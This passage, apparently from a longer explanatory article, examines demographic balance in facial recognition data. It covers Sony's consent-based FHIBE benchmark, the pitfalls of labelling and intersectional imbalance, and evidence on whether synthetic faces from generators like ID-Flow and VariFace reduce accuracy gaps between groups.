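Every participant signed a consent form that explained the risks, and Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time, after which Sony has 30 days to remove their data, release a new version of the dataset and tell every user to delete the old one. Withdrawal cannot undo anything that others have already built with the data.

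These rules did not produce a perfectly balanced dataset. Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and too few older ones. People of African and Asian ancestry are also overrepresented, and people with lighter skin are underrepresented.

The eligibility rules required participants to be adults and pass a short English test, and excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including Illinois. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Real Faces* that Illinois law protects facial data as a biometric identifier. If Sony excluded Illinois for that reason, a law meant to protect residents' facial data also kept them out of a dataset that asked for consent.

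In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the FHIBE project, says that tests with FHIBE found many biases in existing models that nobody had documented. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that Sony has found no dataset from any company that fully meets its standards. FHIBE also records hairstyle, pose and background, so developers can investigate why a performance gap exists, for example by checking whether differences in hair explain a gap between women and men.

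Sony bans training on FHIBE, except to develop methods that detect or reduce bias. Xiang says the team did not want anyone to use the demographic labels to train race or gender classifiers.

The dataset is also far too small for pretraining. The photos cost about $308,500 to collect, or $30 each, and Sony spent another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. At $30 per photo, a dataset the size of BUPT-Balancedface (1.3 million photos) would cost about $39 million, and one the size of LAION-400M would cost about $12 billion. Larger projects might pay less per photo, but web images cost almost nothing to download.

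Testing requires much less data. If a model makes errors on 10% of a random sample of 1,000 people, its true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%, which is precise enough to reveal a large gap between groups. FHIBE is less useful for measuring rare errors within small groups. If its participants were spread evenly over the 50 combinations, each would have only about 40 people. Sony's terms also forbid using FHIBE to evaluate law enforcement tools, including police face recognition.

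### Who decides which group a face belongs to

To balance a dataset, developers need to know which group each person in it belongs to. Participants in FHIBE reported their own ancestry and pronouns, which Sony could not verify from the photos. For web photos, researchers often rely on software that guesses race from the face, such as the error-prone classifier used to test the upsampling programs.

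Labeling errors can be especially harmful when a group is scarce. Suppose a collection has photos of 9,500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and software labels 90% of each group correctly. It will label 450 members of B as B, but it will also label 950 members of A as B, so about two-thirds of the 1,400 people labeled B will belong to A. If a developer combines these 1,400 photos with 1,400 labeled A, the dataset will appear balanced, but only about 16% of the people in it will belong to B.

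Even accurate labels can be too crude. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* used a classifier to score how strongly each face resembled four ethnic groups. Removing a group's highest-scoring people from the training data reduced accuracy much faster than removing its lowest-scoring people. The researchers then removed low-scoring people to even out the groups' scores. Models trained on the remaining data were fairer than models trained on random subsets of similar size, even though the groups no longer had equal numbers of people. However, the scores depend on the classifier and on whoever labelled its training data.

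A dataset can also be balanced on two labels separately but skewed on their combination. Suppose a training set has 1,000 faces:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| White | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Race and age are each perfectly balanced, but only 5% of the faces show older Black people. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the error rate for each combination of race and age is 1/√n, where n is its number of training examples. The model then errs on 4.7% of older white people and 14.1% of older Black people, and these error rates are reversed for younger people.

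On a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations of race and age, the error rate is 9.4% for Black people, white people, younger people and older people, so a developer who checked race and age separately would find no gap.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues propose a similarity score for how close a dataset is to an ideal mix. For each group, it takes the smaller of the actual and ideal shares, then adds these up. If the ideal is an even mix, the dataset above gets a perfect score of 1 for race and for age. The same calculation on the four combinations of race and age gives 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.6. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculate the score for one attribute at a time, which would miss this imbalance.

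### How a generator passes on its skew

Although synthetic faces seem to avoid the cost of collecting photos and the need to get consent, a generator picks up the mix of faces in its training photos, as StyleGAN did from FFHQ. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), which tested face recognition on synthetic faces, notes that its own generator also inherited FFHQ's mix.

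Developers can correct the proportions by filtering, or generating extra faces and discarding those from overrepresented groups. If 10% of a generator's faces are Black, it has to produce about 100,000 faces to yield 10,000 Black faces. Developers can also condition the generator, using a label or written prompt to specify the kind of face it produces.

Neither method adds information about the scarce group. FFHQ has only about 2,800 photos of Black people, judging by the sample that Maluleke and colleagues labelled. A generator could produce a million Black faces from those photos, perhaps in poses and lighting learned from photos of other groups, but it would have little basis for generating features that are common among Black people and absent from the original 2,800.

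In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) show how a method can improve demographic balance without improving variety. They used Flux.2, a general image generator, to produce 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and 1,000 from prompts that cycled through demographic groups. They compared these with 1,000 faces from their own generator, ID-Flow, which creates new identity vectors for a chosen race, age and gender. In the table, 0 for balance means a perfectly even mix, and variety is the average distance between each face's vector and its nearest neighbor's.

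| Method | Imbalance | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| ID-Flow | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts made Flux.2's faces much more evenly distributed across groups, but slightly more alike. ID-Flow did better on both measures, but it produced near-duplicates for combinations of race, age and gender that were rare among the roughly 50,000 real faces it was trained on. After the researchers removed near-duplicates and flawed images, about 15,000 of the 28,000 synthetic people remained, and their ages were less balanced than before.

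### Training face recognition on synthetic faces

Karpukhin and colleagues trained a face recognition model on about 500,000 faces made with ID-Flow, divided equally among demographic groups. On a demographically balanced test, the model scored 0.043 on a measure of unequal accuracy, compared with 0.068 and 0.087 for models trained on two other synthetic datasets. But its overall accuracy on standard tests was lower. The comparison models used different generators, and at least one used a smaller network, so balance may not explain the whole difference.

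They also compared the models' false non-match rates by dividing the rate for the worst-served racial group by the model's overall rate, so a score of 1 means that no group is worse off than average. Their model scored 1.01 at a strict threshold, which is almost perfectly fair by this measure, but the measure favors models that miss many matches. If a model misses 80% of all matches, its score cannot exceed 1.25, even if it misses every match in one group.

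Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed 25 synthetic datasets and compared the accuracy of models trained on real faces with that of models trained on synthetic ones. The table shows some of their results on RFW, the test used in most of the retraining experiments.

| Training data | African | Asian | White | Indian | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace-4M (real) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 1.9 points |
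| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 4.1 points |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 7.9 points |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 6.1 points |
| DigiFace-1M (synthetic) | 65.6% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 7.0 points |

*VariFace* (2024) gives the strongest support for synthetic data. It describes a generator designed to represent minority groups better. A model trained on the generated faces was more accurate on every group than one trained on CASIA-WebFace, and the accuracy gap between groups was much smaller. But the dataset is not public, so the result is hard to check. Training on WebFace-4M, a larger collection of real photos, still gave higher accuracy for every group and a smaller gap than training on the synthetic faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that every model did best on white faces, and that models trained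 on synthetic faces usually did worst on African ones.

Synthetic data can also widen gaps if nobody controls its demographic mix. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) compared models on photos with similar pose, quality and brightness, using a threshold that allowed 10% false matches. A model trained on CASIA-WebFace recognized between 98.8% and 99.8% of same-person pairs in every group. A model trained on a similar number of synthetic faces, generated from randomly sampled identities, recognized 94.9% of pairs for white women but 82.2% for Asian women. The first model's gap was smaller partly because its near-perfect scores left little room for one.

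The same study found that models trained on synthetic data struggle to tell similar people apart. Only one of the 11 tested did better than chance on identical twins, and only barely, while the best model trained on real photos was right 64% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because generators make every synthetic person look unlike all the others, so the training data contains no siblings or other close lookalikes. This could also affect demographic gaps, since false matches tend to occur between people who look alike.

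Even a varied synthetic dataset can be unrealistic. Mi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFace*, found that the average face in several synthetic datasets differed from the average real face, for example in color tone. They attribute this to the identity vectors used to train the generators. These vectors also contain traces of the particular photo, such as lighting and expression, which a generator can learn to treat as part of a person's identity. Randomly altering the vectors during training weakened this association and improved the accuracy of face recognition models trained on the resulting faces. Balancing the number of faces in each group would not by itself remove the association.

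Most of these generators also depend on real photos that researchers collected without consent. The photos in CASIA-WebFace, for instance, came from the film website IMDb. Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 16 real training datasets, and the original creators no longer distribute 10 of them. DigiFace-1M avoids the consent problem by using 3D models built from scans of consenting people, but the model trained on it was by far the least accurate in the table.
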